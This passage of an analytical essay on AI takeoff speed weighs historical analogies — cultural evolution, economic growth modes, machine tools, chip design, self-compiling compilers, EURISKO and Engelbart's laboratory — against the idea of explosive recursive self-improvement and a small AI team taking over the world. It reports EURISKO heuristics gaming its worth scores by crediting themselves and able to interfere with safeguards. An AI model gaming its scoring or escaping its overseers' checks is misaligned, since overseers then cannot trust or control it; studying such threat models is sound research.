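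Ngo gives a 50 percent chance that simple changes would have made animals much better at culture, and a 30 percent chance that AI developers will continually pursue all simple, powerful changes. If Christiano's reply required both claims and they were independent, it would have only a 15 percent chance of being right. But the second claim is stronger than his reply requires. Developers can overlook many ideas and still make steady progress, as long as no single one is worth more than years of ordinary improvement.

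One of Ngo's footnotes gives a good argument for Christiano's view. An animal must do everything it needs to survive, so a partial ability may be worth little to it. People working with an AI system can supply the skills it lacks, so a partly capable system can already be useful. This makes a smooth rise in economic value more likely, at least while people remain part of the work. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

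### Pope's argument about lost learning

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that the jump happened because culture gave humans a way to pass on some of what they had learned. He observes that animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and only a slight change in the mix of genes reaches the next generation.

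To estimate the effect, Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates per second over a generation of 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

Even if only one ten-thousandth of this learning entered the culture, that would still be about 126,000 updates per generation. Pope counts a generation of genetic change as one update, so he concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

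The figure depends on treating a moment of learning and a generation of selection as comparable units. It also counts everything a person learns, although the group already knows most of it, such as how to walk and speak. The long history of the hand axe suggests that for more than a million years, the share of learning that was both new to the group and lasting was far below one in ten thousand. Pope convincingly explains why culture could be so fast, but explaining when it became fast requires something like the copying threshold.

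His mechanism does improve on Christiano's in one respect. A change in what selection favoured could at most have sped up genetic evolution, which still had to wait for each new generation. Culture let people improve their abilities without waiting for their genes to change, as if the Chicago pile had passed the point where the neutrons released immediately by fission could sustain the reaction without the delayed ones.

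### What AI training would need for a similar jump

Pope argues that nobody trains AI the way evolution produced humans. To recreate the jump, developers would have to put about a billion times as much effort into individual systems' learning as into the process that designs those systems. They would also have to throw away almost everything each system learned, and then a later system would have to find a way to keep it.

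Developers actually put most of a project's computing power into training one large model, after using smaller models to choose its settings. They do train new models from scratch, but Pope points out that each leading model uses much more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, then recovering all the computing power spent on earlier models would add only

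0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + … ≈ 0.11

or 11 percent to the newest one. Language models also learn from human writing from the start, so they do not have to invent culture before they can benefit from it.

The strongest remaining parallel is learning during use. A language model can work out how to solve a problem during a long task, but by default it loses this knowledge when the session ends. A jump like the human one would require that systems learn a lot of new and useful knowledge this way, that developers are losing nearly all of it, and that a method that needs few resources lets later systems use it. The retained knowledge would also have to improve the systems much more than ordinary training with the same computing power. Developers can already save such work and train on it, and Pope's list of advances includes using language models to write their own training examples. The barrier to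 keeping knowledge is therefore much lower than death was for animals, which leaves less room for a sudden gain. But the size of the remaining gain depends on how much of what systems learn during use is new, which Pope's arithmetic cannot determine.

Pope thinks a fast takeoff could happen if AI systems contribute more to AI research than people do, or if they gather new training data for themselves. He expects a smaller jump than the one culture brought, because neither change would suddenly make learning many thousands of times faster. But a much smaller jump could still be large. One ten thousand times smaller than his estimate for culture would still make progress ten times as fast.

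### Slow growth after the threshold

The human case probably involved both a slow feedback loop and a threshold. Genetic change was slow, whether measured in years or in generations. Cultural learning could be much faster, but only after people retained enough of what they learned for improvements to build up.

Crossing the threshold did not start an immediate explosion. Between 600,000 years ago and the start of farming about 12,000 years ago, cumulative culture had almost 30,000 generations to grow. Even steady growth of 0.1 percent per generation would have multiplied its content by nearly six trillion. Nothing in the archaeological record suggests growth on that scale. The loop gain must have stayed extremely close to one, or growth must have stalled repeatedly, perhaps because groups were small, lost knowledge or ran short of food.

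This history supports two of the three lessons that Hanson drew from human intelligence in 1998. Growth was social, since almost nobody could have invented the later tools alone, and most of it came from small improvements. The history fits his other lesson, that improvers make the large, easy gains first, less well. Cumulative culture brought far larger gains than any earlier change in the human lineage, yet it came after millions of years of smaller gains, because natural selection could not favour an ability for what it would make possible later.

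## Farming, industry and economic growth

People began to farm about 12,000 years ago and to build an industrial economy less than 300 years ago. By most estimates, the world economy now grows thousands of times as fast as it did before farming. Economists often explain this acceleration with a feedback loop, in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. The changes to farming and industry seemed slow to those who lived through them, and sceptics of a fast AI takeoff often cite them as models for AI.

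### The loop between people and ideas

Any number of people can use the same invention, so inventing something takes no more work in a large population than in a small one. The economist Michael Kremer built a model on this fact in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. He also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that population grows whenever income per person is above a certain level, until crowding brings income back down.

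With a fixed amount of land, output in the model is

A × p^(2/3)

where A is the level of technology and p is the population. (The exponent reflects Kremer's estimate that at most a third of output goes to landowners.) Suppose technology improves by 1 percent. Income per person rises at first, and the population then has to grow by about 3 percent to bring it back down. Those extra people raise the growth rate of technology by 3 percent. The exponent e in the growth equation is therefore 1 + 3 = 4, far above one.

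The model predicts that population grows faster the larger it is. Kremer tested this on population estimates that run from 125,000 people in one million BC to 5.3 billion in 1990. The growth rate rises from 0.0003 percent a year to 2 percent in the 1960s, so the doubling time falls from about 230,000 years to 34. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year. Kremer also found that, among societies that had no contact with each other, those that started with larger populations later had faster technological change.

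Kremer considered and rejected the idea that technology sped up its own growth regardless of population size. To match the history of population, every doubling of technology would have had to raise its growth rate eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without any such increase in its growth rate.

If Kremer is right, the feedback loop depends on people, which limits how quickly each cycle can happen. However good the existing ideas are, a child still needs about twenty years to grow up and contribute new ones.

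### How long it took to domesticate cereals

When the ears of wild wheat and barley ripen, they shatter and scatter their grain. A few mutant plants keep their grain on the ear, which is a disadvantage in the wild. But people who harvest ripe ears and sow part of the crop collect more grain from the mutants and so spread them. After enough harvests, most of the crop no longer shatters and depends on people to sow it.

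Archaeologists can follow this change because shattering leaves a smooth scar on the stem, while threshing leaves a rough one. According to *Human-Plant Coevolution*, early finds from the Fertile Crescent seemed to show a rapid transition under strong human selection, but richer finds have since pointed to a much longer one. Fuller (2017), in *Long and attenuated*, reports that plants lost shattering and gained larger grains gradually, over 2,000 to 4,000 years. *A re‐evaluation of the domestication bottleneck from archaeogenomic evidence* describes the selection as weak, comparable to natural selection. *Transition From Wild to Domesticated Pearl Millet (Pennisetum glaucum)* estimates that grain size in Mali increased by about 0.01 percent a year at first and 0.04 percent later. Millet has one generation a year, so this was two to eight times the rate that Nilsson and Pelger assumed for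 the eye.

The traits did not change together. *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* (Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues, 2026) examines barley from two sites in southern Jordan. People lived at one of them, el-Hemmeh, between about 9400 and 8700 BC and again between about 7500 and 7000 BC. The barley ears were wild in the first period and mostly domesticated in the second, yet average grain breadth rose only from 2.40 to 2.47 millimetres. Chemical traces in the grain showed that larger grains tended to come from plants with more water. Whitlam and colleagues conclude that large grains were at first partly a response to growing conditions, and that people managed these cereals for a long time without tilling the soil as later farmers did.

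*The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming* reports signs of small-scale cultivation at Ohalo II, a camp in Israel about 23,000 years old. They include sickle blades, early weeds and an unusual share of non-shattering ears. There is no evidence that anyone continued this cultivation, and wheat and barley were not fully domesticated until some ten thousand years later. For China, *Macro-Process of Past Plant Subsistence from the Upper Paleolithic to Middle Neolithic* estimates that the whole shift from foraging to farming took about 30,000 years, but this counts from the first deliberate use of grass seeds.

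Not everyone accepts the long timescale. *When half is more than the whole* warns against a simple reading of the proportions of shattering and non-shattering ears, which are some of the main evidence for slow domestication. If it is right, the plants may have changed faster than the finds suggest, though farming as a way of life would still have taken millennia to spread.

### From surplus to writing

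In Yudkowsky's example of a cascade, farming produced surplus food that fed specialists, and records of debt led to writing. Non-shattering cereals became dominant across the Fertile Crescent between about 7500 and 6300 BC, and writing appeared in Mesopotamia late in the fourth millennium BC. This part of the cascade therefore took three to four thousand years, or more than a hundred generations.

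In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel suggests that farming made faster growth possible because groups on the move can hardly accumulate capital. Farmers could build up herds of draft animals, clear more land each generation and keep improving their crops. But muscles and plants still supplied nearly all their energy, and news travelled no faster than a horse or a sailing ship.

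The cascade was quick by earlier standards. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* points out that settled farming, draft animals, metallurgy, writing and cities all appeared within the last 10,000 years, after a far longer period in which modern humans made extremely slow progress.

### The Industrial Revolution in Britain

British growth figures show no sudden break. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents the history of British output as a smooth curve on which the Industrial Revolution does not stand out. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered older estimates of growth for 1760 to 1830, and both their figures and the later ones by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues put the growth of output per person well below 1 percent a year. Kremer also describes a gradual change, with growth in income per person rising from 0.5 to 2 percent a year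 over the nineteenth century. That rise shortened the time income takes to double from about 140 years to 35.

Robert Allen, another economic historian, traces the start of this acceleration to a chain of causes, which Garfinkel summarises. Expanding trade made England richer and pushed up wages. High wages made it worthwhile to replace workers with machines, and England had unusually cheap coal to run them. Jobs in trade and manufacturing also encouraged people to learn to read and calculate. Together these conditions made research and development profitable, and from then on growth could sustain itself. In Allen's account, a cascade raised the loop gain until it passed one. Coal mattered little before the nineteenth century, so it can't explain why world population was already growing faster by then.

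An economy gains little from a new machine while the machine is still inefficient and few people own one. Crafts found that the steam engine added little to British productivity before 1830. Its effect peaked about a century after James Watt's patent of 1769, once high-pressure engines had made steam power cheaper and more widely useful.

The economist Paul David described a different kind of delay in American factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. When owners first bought electric motors, they mostly used them to turn the same shafts. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because the owner could then arrange the building around the flow of work. But this often required a new building, and many owners kept the old one as long as it was usable. Public power stations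 opened in the early 1880s, but the surge in factory productivity came only in the 1920s.

The bottleneck in electrification was reorganising factories. This supports the view that AI will take a long time to change the wider economy. It is weaker evidence about how fast AI itself can improve, since engineers could design better electric motors without waiting for factories to be rebuilt.

### Growth modes and hyperbolic growth

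Robin Hanson's main contribution to this subject, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), is awkward for his own side of the takeoff debate. He modelled the world economy's total output over two million years and found that a few periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last, describe it well. The last column below is calculated from his doubling times.

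| Growth mode | Doubling time | Largest part of growth from | Growth over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 0.015 percent |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 4 percent |
| Transition to industry | 58 years | 1730 | 82 percent |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | tenfold |

Hanson thought the 58-year mode was probably a product of the method, which can describe a gradual transition only by adding an extra mode. He preferred a version with only three modes, which blend into each other. In that version, the industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the world fully reaches it only around 2020. If the next mode is faster by a similar factor, the world economy will double every one to three weeks.

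He was more confident about the speed than the date. One way of projecting the past intervals put the next transition in 1976 or 1996, both already past when he wrote. Other ways gave dates between 2067 and 2120. When he fitted the preferred version only to data up to 1900, it placed the industrial mode forty years too late but estimated its doubling time almost exactly. These estimates all rest on two or three past transitions.

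Hanson also explained why such transitions are rare. Many industries grow faster than the economy around them, but nearly all slow down as the size of that economy becomes a bottleneck. Very occasionally, one changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match.

David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described the same history with a single accelerating curve. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used the equation

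growth rate = s × yᴮ

where y is world output and s is a constant. B equals e − 1, so growth accelerates whenever B is above zero. Economists call this hyperbolic growth. Using estimates back to 10,000 BC, Roodman put B at 0.55, so that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent.

Such a curve rises to infinity at a finite date. Roodman added random shocks to the model, which could have prevented an explosion, but they made almost no difference. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. He accepts that infinite output conflicts with the laws of physics, and takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it has seemed over the last two centuries. It might grow much faster, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse.

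An earlier forecast of this kind is a reason not to take the date literally. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Its growth rate began to fall within about a decade.

The two models disagree more about the past than about the future. Hanson's model has smaller errors but more adjustable parameters. Roodman's model has trouble with the Industrial Revolution. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, it could not easily explain how high output was in 1820. In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Roodman wrote that growth may well speed up in episodes, but that this would not make the future any tamer, because a series of ever faster modes also leads towards a singularity.

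### Weak data on ancient growth

Garfinkel examined the figures behind these curves and found very little support for hyperbolic growth before modern times. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The best-grounded data sets, some based on radiocarbon dates, conflicted at least weakly with the hypothesis. He is confident that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as a long-running trend.

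The data sets also do not independently confirm each other. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) explains that Bradford De Long built his series for world output on Kremer's population figures, which drew on an atlas by McEvedy and Jones. Angus Maddison also relied heavily on that atlas for everything before 1500. De Long estimated ancient incomes from the rate of population growth. Hanson used De Long's series for the period since 10,000 BC, so his farming mode is only as reliable as the guesses about population.

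Kremer considered whether McEvedy and Jones's own theory had biased the population figures they compiled. He argued that they expected population to rise after a great invention and then level off, which would make his own pattern harder to find. This answers the concern about bias, but not the objection that the figures are guesses.

In a reply to Garfinkel, Paul Christiano offered an argument that needs fewer data. Suppose population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BC. It would then have multiplied about 13,000-fold by AD 1, which implies a world population of perhaps 13,000 in 10,000 BC. This is far too few, so growth must have sped up at some point after farming began. But the argument is sensitive to the population figure for AD 1. If population only doubled over the following 1,500 years, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase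 before AD 1, which is plausible without any acceleration. Christiano accepted that an error of this size was possible.

The objection therefore removes much of the evidence for a smooth curve between farming and industry. It does not affect the much better evidence that growth rose sharply over the last few centuries.

### Falling birth rates

Kremer's loop depends on people having more children as their incomes rise, and in the twentieth century they stopped doing so. His model allows for this. As technology improves faster, population growth eventually cannot keep up, so income per person rises. Richer parents have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and partly because they spend more on each child's education. World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has fallen since.

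Kremer's figures show how much this matters. In a more general version of his model, technology improves at a rate proportional to

p^1.2 × A^0.4

As long as population responds to technology as before, e is 4. If population stays fixed, only the second term can grow, and e drops to 0.4. The research process, which used to accelerate, then fizzles out.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this change to reconcile the acceleration of world output over 10,000 years with the steady growth of income per person in the richest countries over the last 150 years. On this view, growth stopped accelerating because the feedback loop lost one of its links. This explanation is incomplete, since Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7 percent.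 A rising share of people working in research may have made up the difference, but that share cannot rise forever.

A reader of *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's general-audience account of his work, objected that models of early growth normally stop working at some point, and that nobody should read much into it when Roodman's does. The objection holds against a forecast that simply extends the curve, but it is less convincing if something could replace the missing link in the feedback process. In *Historical economic growth trends*, AI Impacts considers doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years impossible without radical changes in fertility, but adds that this limit might not apply if machines could substitute for human labour.

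### How fast the transitions were

In Hanson's second mode, farming, the world economy grew by about 4 percent over fifty years. Harvests varied by far more than that, so nobody could have noticed the trend. But both transitions were short relative to the doubling time of the previous mode. Domesticating cereals took 2,000 to 4,000 years, or 1 to 2 percent of the hunting economy's doubling time. The transition to industry, from 1730 to 1903, took about a fifth of the farming economy's doubling time. The same fractions of today's 15-year doubling time are two or three months for the first transition and three years for the second.

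Two cases are far too few for a forecast, and nobody has shown that a transition should take a fixed fraction of the old doubling time. But the comparison does show that AI need not take centuries just because farming and industry did, since everything else also moved slowly at the time.

Hanson gave an example in which a new growth mode has a just noticeable effect on world growth in 2041. Six years later, the economy is growing by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. People would have at most a few years' warning from the aggregate figures. They might have more if they knew where to look, because a new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy. For instance, the number of scientific journals was already doubling every 15 years around 1750, when world output took about a century to double.

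Christiano expects such warning signs with AI too. In his example, an automated sector doubles every one or two years, and by the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth. Growth would then rise over several years, which fits his forecast that the economy will go through a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling.

AI Impacts asked whether history has always followed this pattern, with every doubling preceded by one that took at most four times as long. Kremer's table allows a rough check for the period when population and output grew together. The rise from 900 million people in 1800 to 1.8 billion in 1920 fits the pattern easily, since population had already doubled in under 300 years by the late 1780s. The rise from 7 million in 4000 BC to 14 million in 3000 BC doesn't fit, because it took 1,000 years and the fastest doubling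 completed before it had taken about 17,000. On these figures, the farming transition lacked the intermediate step that Christiano expects, but they come from the part of the table that Garfinkel traced to a single paragraph.

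## Tools used to make better tools

In a 2008 blog post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson also describes economic growth in terms of tools. He says that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Tools can aid each other in a cycle, where A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. When the cycle is short and the aid is strong, all the tools in it improve unusually fast, which Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon run out, and he counts at most three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

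Tools used to make better tools are a closer parallel to AI research than eyes or harvests are, because each round produces tools that are used directly in the next. But these tools differ greatly in how much of the work they do.

### Machine tools

A machine tool cuts metal into parts, including the parts of other machine tools. Around 1800, the English engineer Henry Maudslay built a lathe for cutting accurate screws. Workers usually held the cutting tool by hand on older lathes, but Maudslay mounted it on a sliding carriage. A long screw called the lead screw moved the carriage along the turning metal at a fixed rate, so the new screw's thread was a copy of the lead screw's. Instrument makers had used similar arrangements before him, but he made them practical for heavier engineering.

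A screw cut on a lathe inherits the errors of the lathe's lead screw and gains a few more from wear and vibration, so a series of lathes that only copied each other would slowly get less accurate. Accuracy improved because people found ways to make a part more accurate than the tool that cut it. The Victorian biographer Samuel Smiles describes a Maudslay screw that ran in a nut with 600 threads. Such a nut touches many of the screw's threads at once, so their errors partly cancel out. If the errors were independent, averaging over 600 threads would reduce the typical error to about 1/24 of that of a single thread.

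Joseph Whitworth, who had worked for Maudslay, promoted another such method for making flat surfaces. Two metal plates can fit together perfectly even if one is hollow and the other domed. But if three plates fit together in every pairing, all three must be flat. A worker can therefore make three flat plates without a flat surface to start from, by scraping down the high spots of three rough plates in turn until every pair fits.

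Maudslay's workshop micrometer, built in about 1805, could reportedly measure to a ten-thousandth of an inch. In 1851 Whitworth exhibited a measuring machine that he said could detect a millionth of an inch. By these claims, the precision of the best instruments doubled about every seven years, though ordinary workshops were much less precise.

In this loop, the machine mostly guided the cut, while people designed the next machine, measured its errors and worked out how to remove them. A better lathe made the next one cheaper to build and new designs easier to try, but it didn't help anyone think of the three-plate method. Such ideas spread mainly through people who trained in one workshop and later opened their own, so the cycle time was closer to the length of a career than to the few weeks or months it takes to build a lathe.

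### Chips designed with chips

Computers also do part of the design work. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, whose engineers design each new microprocessor on computers that run on earlier ones. Faster chips allow more sophisticated simulations and let software take over more of the design work from the many hundreds of people involved in each chip. Naam saw a direct feedback loop between Intel's products and its abilities, yet the company's growth had slowed as it got larger.

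A company's growth is a poor measure of this loop, because sales can slow while the chips keep improving. For a more direct measure, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues compared Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, with the research effort behind it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The rate of doubling stayed roughly the same from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 it took about 18 times as many researchers to sustain as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, here the growth rate per researcher, had therefore fallen by the same factor, halving about every ten years.

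Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three million-fold, so researchers had enormously better computers to work with. The next doubling became harder to achieve faster than better computers made the research easier. A rough calculation shows by how much. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, then with a constant number of them the growth rate would have fallen as the inverse of Aᵇ, where A is the number of transistors and

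b = ln 18 / ln 3,000,000 ≈ 0.19

The exponent e in the growth equation is therefore about 0.81, which includes all the help that chip designers got from better chips. At that value, if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, each doubling would have taken about 14 percent longer than the one before, and the number of transistors would have grown about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of three-million-fold.

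The loop gain was therefore below one, in the sense that each fixed amount of research produced slightly fewer doublings than the one before. A wider loop through the market kept Moore's law going, as better chips brought in more money, which paid for more researchers. This loop was slower because companies had to sell their products and universities had to train new researchers.

The calculation can't separate the growing difficulty of the problem from the help that better chips gave researchers. Design software may have made each researcher many times more productive while the remaining problems became harder by an even larger factor. The exponent would also be different for another measure of progress, such as chip speed or the cost of a calculation.

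Vinding uses Naam's example to argue that "machines building machines" would be less of a revolution than it seems, because human ingenuity is already only one part of a large system of tools, some of which do calculations that no person could do. He also expects that if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on better software, other bottlenecks, such as hardware production and energy, would soon appear. Bloom and colleagues' result weakens the first point. If people were only a minor part of the system, chip makers would not have needed 18 times as many people. The second point is stronger, but it leaves open how much progress software could make before reaching those bottlenecks.

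### Compilers that compile themselves

An ordinary optimizing compiler gains speed only once from optimizing its own code. Yudkowsky also considered a compiler that never has time to try every possible improvement. If this compiler makes itself faster, it can try more improvements on the next run.

Suppose the first run makes the compiler 20 percent faster. It now gets 20 percent more done in the same time, so the second run achieves a total speed-up of 24 percent over the original. The third run brings the total to 24.8 percent, and the series settles at

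20 / (1 − 0.2) = 25 percent

The loop gain is 0.2, so all the later rounds together add only a quarter of the first improvement. Yudkowsky called even this unrealistic, because it assumes that twice as much searching finds twice as much improvement. A sensibly designed compiler tries the most promising changes first, so the extra searching would probably find less.

A compiler translates programs without human help and faster than any person could, but people have to invent each new kind of optimization. In 1998, Todd Proebsting, a computer scientist at Microsoft, estimated that advances in compiler optimization double the speed of programs every 18 years. He assumed that a good compiler makes typical programs run about four times as fast as they would without optimization, and that people had taken about 36 years to achieve those two doublings. His estimate, known as Proebsting's law, amounts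 to an improvement of about 4 percent a year, while he put the improvement in hardware at about 60 percent. At that rate, hardware would become almost 5,000 times as fast in 18 years.

Proebsting's law is a rough estimate based on round numbers, and it covers only the speed of the finished program. A compiler also lets people write in a language much easier to use than machine code, and Proebsting suggested that research on programmers' productivity might be more worthwhile. Higher productivity could also strengthen the feedback loop more than faster programs do, because it helps people write the next compiler, though they would still have to decide what that compiler should do.

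### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat also tried to automate the search for better methods. He completed his first attempt, AM (the Automated Mathematician), in 1976. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb for exploring them. One was to look for examples of a new concept, and another was to study the inverse of any interesting function. By modifying and combining its concepts, AM arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication and the primes. After about 200 discoveries, however, it began to produce concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even, and the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, remarks that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

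Lenat thought AM had run out of suitable heuristics, since he had written them for sets and the program was now working on numbers. Lenat and Brown recall in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that it seemed straightforward to add heuristics as one more subject for AM to explore. This idea became EURISKO, which took about six years to produce good results.

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program of the same name that stored heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, with labelled slots for a heuristic's conditions, its actions and a score for its worth. This allowed heuristics to modify other heuristics. One heuristic recommended generalizing any operation that had often been successful. A heuristic called H12 had often been successful, so the program generalized it by replacing an AND in its conditions with an OR. The new version passed a quick first test of relevance much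 more often, but it was never truly relevant more often than the old one, so the program deleted it. EURISKO then created several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake and recorded how well each performed. It permanently kept one that ruled out replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

EURISKO had its greatest success in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of up to 100 spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, choosing about fifty features for each ship. Lenat, who had never played the game, entered 146 concepts from it by hand. The program simulated battles between fleets, compared the winner with the loser and turned the differences into design rules. Johnson reports that it ran about 10,000 battles. Lenat put the computing time at 1,300 hours, or about eight minutes per battle.

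Most players at the 1981 national tournament brought about twenty ships with enormous guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Its first opponent destroyed fifty of these ships but lost all but one of its own. Lenat won with this fleet, and he won again in 1982 with a new one after the organizers changed the rules. Some of the program's more general heuristics still worked under the new rules, including one that favoured nearly extreme designs. After his second win, the organizers asked him not to enter again.

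Many of EURISKO's best ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat accepted that such ideas had little application to real naval design.

He also estimated the program's share of the work, which few people have done for a tool of this kind. After about every twelve hours of computing, he removed heuristics he considered wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the 1981 victory and EURISKO 40 percent, adding that neither could have won alone. But this split applies to designing a fleet, and EURISKO's share in improving its own methods was probably much smaller.

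EURISKO's record in mathematics gives some idea of how well it improved its own heuristics. Lenat gave it fifty mathematical heuristics, which covered most of what AM's heuristics had done. The program spent about a quarter of its time trying to create new heuristics and types of slot. After about 500 hours, it had found 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful types of slot, but no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. EURISKO could also change the code that controlled its own operation, but Lenat reports that this always led to bugs.

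The scoring system caused another problem. One of the first new heuristics quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that all it did was add its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code and could have interfered with any safeguard, so he had to put a small part of the code out of their reach.

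Heuristics could still greatly improve a search. In a simulation of evolution, the animals hardly progressed when mutations were random, as they were in Lenski's bacteria, but improved rapidly once heuristics guided the mutations. The program recorded which changes tended to occur together in successful animals and made them together in later ones, so a single offspring could have thicker fur, more fat and smaller ears.

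### Why EURISKO stalled

Yudkowsky considered EURISKO more recursive than either humans or natural selection, but thought it "ran out of steam" because its improvements did not lead to enough new ones. He blamed a lack of insight, since EURISKO's changes to itself were either blind or followed simple rules.

In 1983, Lenat himself attributed AM's problems to the way it represented knowledge. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short program in the language Lisp. Because Lisp has close ties to mathematics, a small change to such a program often produced another meaningful concept. As AM built more complicated concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes mostly produced nonsense. Heuristics were even longer, and their conditions or actions could fill more than a page.

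Lenat solved this by dividing each heuristic among many specialized slots. This reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and the same simple changes began to produce good heuristics again. People did most of this redesign, though EURISKO could also create new types of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found. These kept the pieces from growing too long again as the program's knowledge increased.

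Soon afterwards, Lenat turned to Cyc, a project to give computers a large store of common-sense knowledge. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, write that the two main limitations of large software are that it fails on problems its builders did not foresee and that it takes a great deal of human labour. According to LessWrong's article on EURISKO, the need to enter many new concepts and heuristics for every new subject limited the program and led Lenat to Cyc. Hanson found Lenat's reasons for pursuing Cyc plausible and complained that Yudkowsky had dismissed the project without saying what was wrong with those reasons.

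These explanations are compatible. Whether EURISKO lacked insight, a good representation or common sense, Lenat had to supply what was missing. He provided a new first improvement for each subject, and the program amplified it for a while. Nobody measured the loop gain, though, and nearly all the evidence comes from Lenat himself. *Found*, a post on the Retrocomputing Forum, reports that source code for AM, and possibly for EURISKO, has turned up in public archives, which may allow others to test his claims.

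### Engelbart's laboratory

Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, wanted to make toolmakers more capable. In a 1962 report, he proposed using computers for "augmenting human intellect", which he defined as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation" (quoted in Nielsen 2015). He planned for his team to build computer tools and use them in its own work to build better ones. In 1968, he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing.

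In 2008, Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool, which keeps a set of mutually improving tools to itself until it can take over most industries. He then asked why Engelbart's team had not pulled far ahead of everyone else. Engelbart never claimed that his team could do anything like what UberTool does, but Hanson thought Engelbart had come closer to such a plan than anyone else he knew. Engelbart recognized earlier than most that computer tools could improve each other, knew in detail what they would look like, and led a skilled team for years. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

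As in 1998, Hanson stressed small improvements. He argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that letting Engelbart travel forward in time to see modern software would have made much difference. He asked why, if UberTool is implausible, anyone should expect a small team of AI systems, or a single one, to improve itself and take over the world.

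Yudkowsky replied that the feedback from Engelbart's tools to toolmaking was too weak. Cutting and pasting text is much easier on a computer than on a typewriter, but most of the work of writing is thinking of good arguments and sentences. If Engelbart overestimated the share of the work spent struggling with the typewriter by a factor of ten, an expected improvement of 20 percent would be only 2 percent. The same applied to inventing new software, where the hardest part was thinking.

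The second weakness was the team's dependence on the outside world. It needed chips, electricity and ideas from elsewhere, and its tools did nothing to improve how other people produced them. If a team creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, then making its members 50 percent more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5 percent. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the rest of the world has a thousand times as many people working on the problem. The team's tools raise its productivity by 50 percent, which leads to a further 10 percent and then 1 percent. Together these gains multiply its output by

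1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01 ≈ 1.67

so the outside world still does about 600 times as much.

Hanson found it hard to believe Yudkowsky's suggestion that modern computers make office workers only 10 percent more productive, especially at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that only the part of the gain that people can reinvest in better tools matters for the feedback loop, and that ordinary office work contributes little to it. He doubted that computer science would be much less advanced today without the mouse. Neither of them had measured the reinvestable part, and Yudkowsky's percentages are guesses. But his distinction between total and reinvestable gains is sound, and it explains how computers could change nearly every office without causing an explosion in toolmaking.

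Engelbart's laboratory is also an imperfect test. It closed because it lacked both money and progress, and it shared its ideas, whereas UberTool would have kept them secret. Its failure to pull ahead is evidence against explosive improvement within one small group, but weaker evidence about how fast the whole field could improve, since the mouse and hypertext eventually spread widely.

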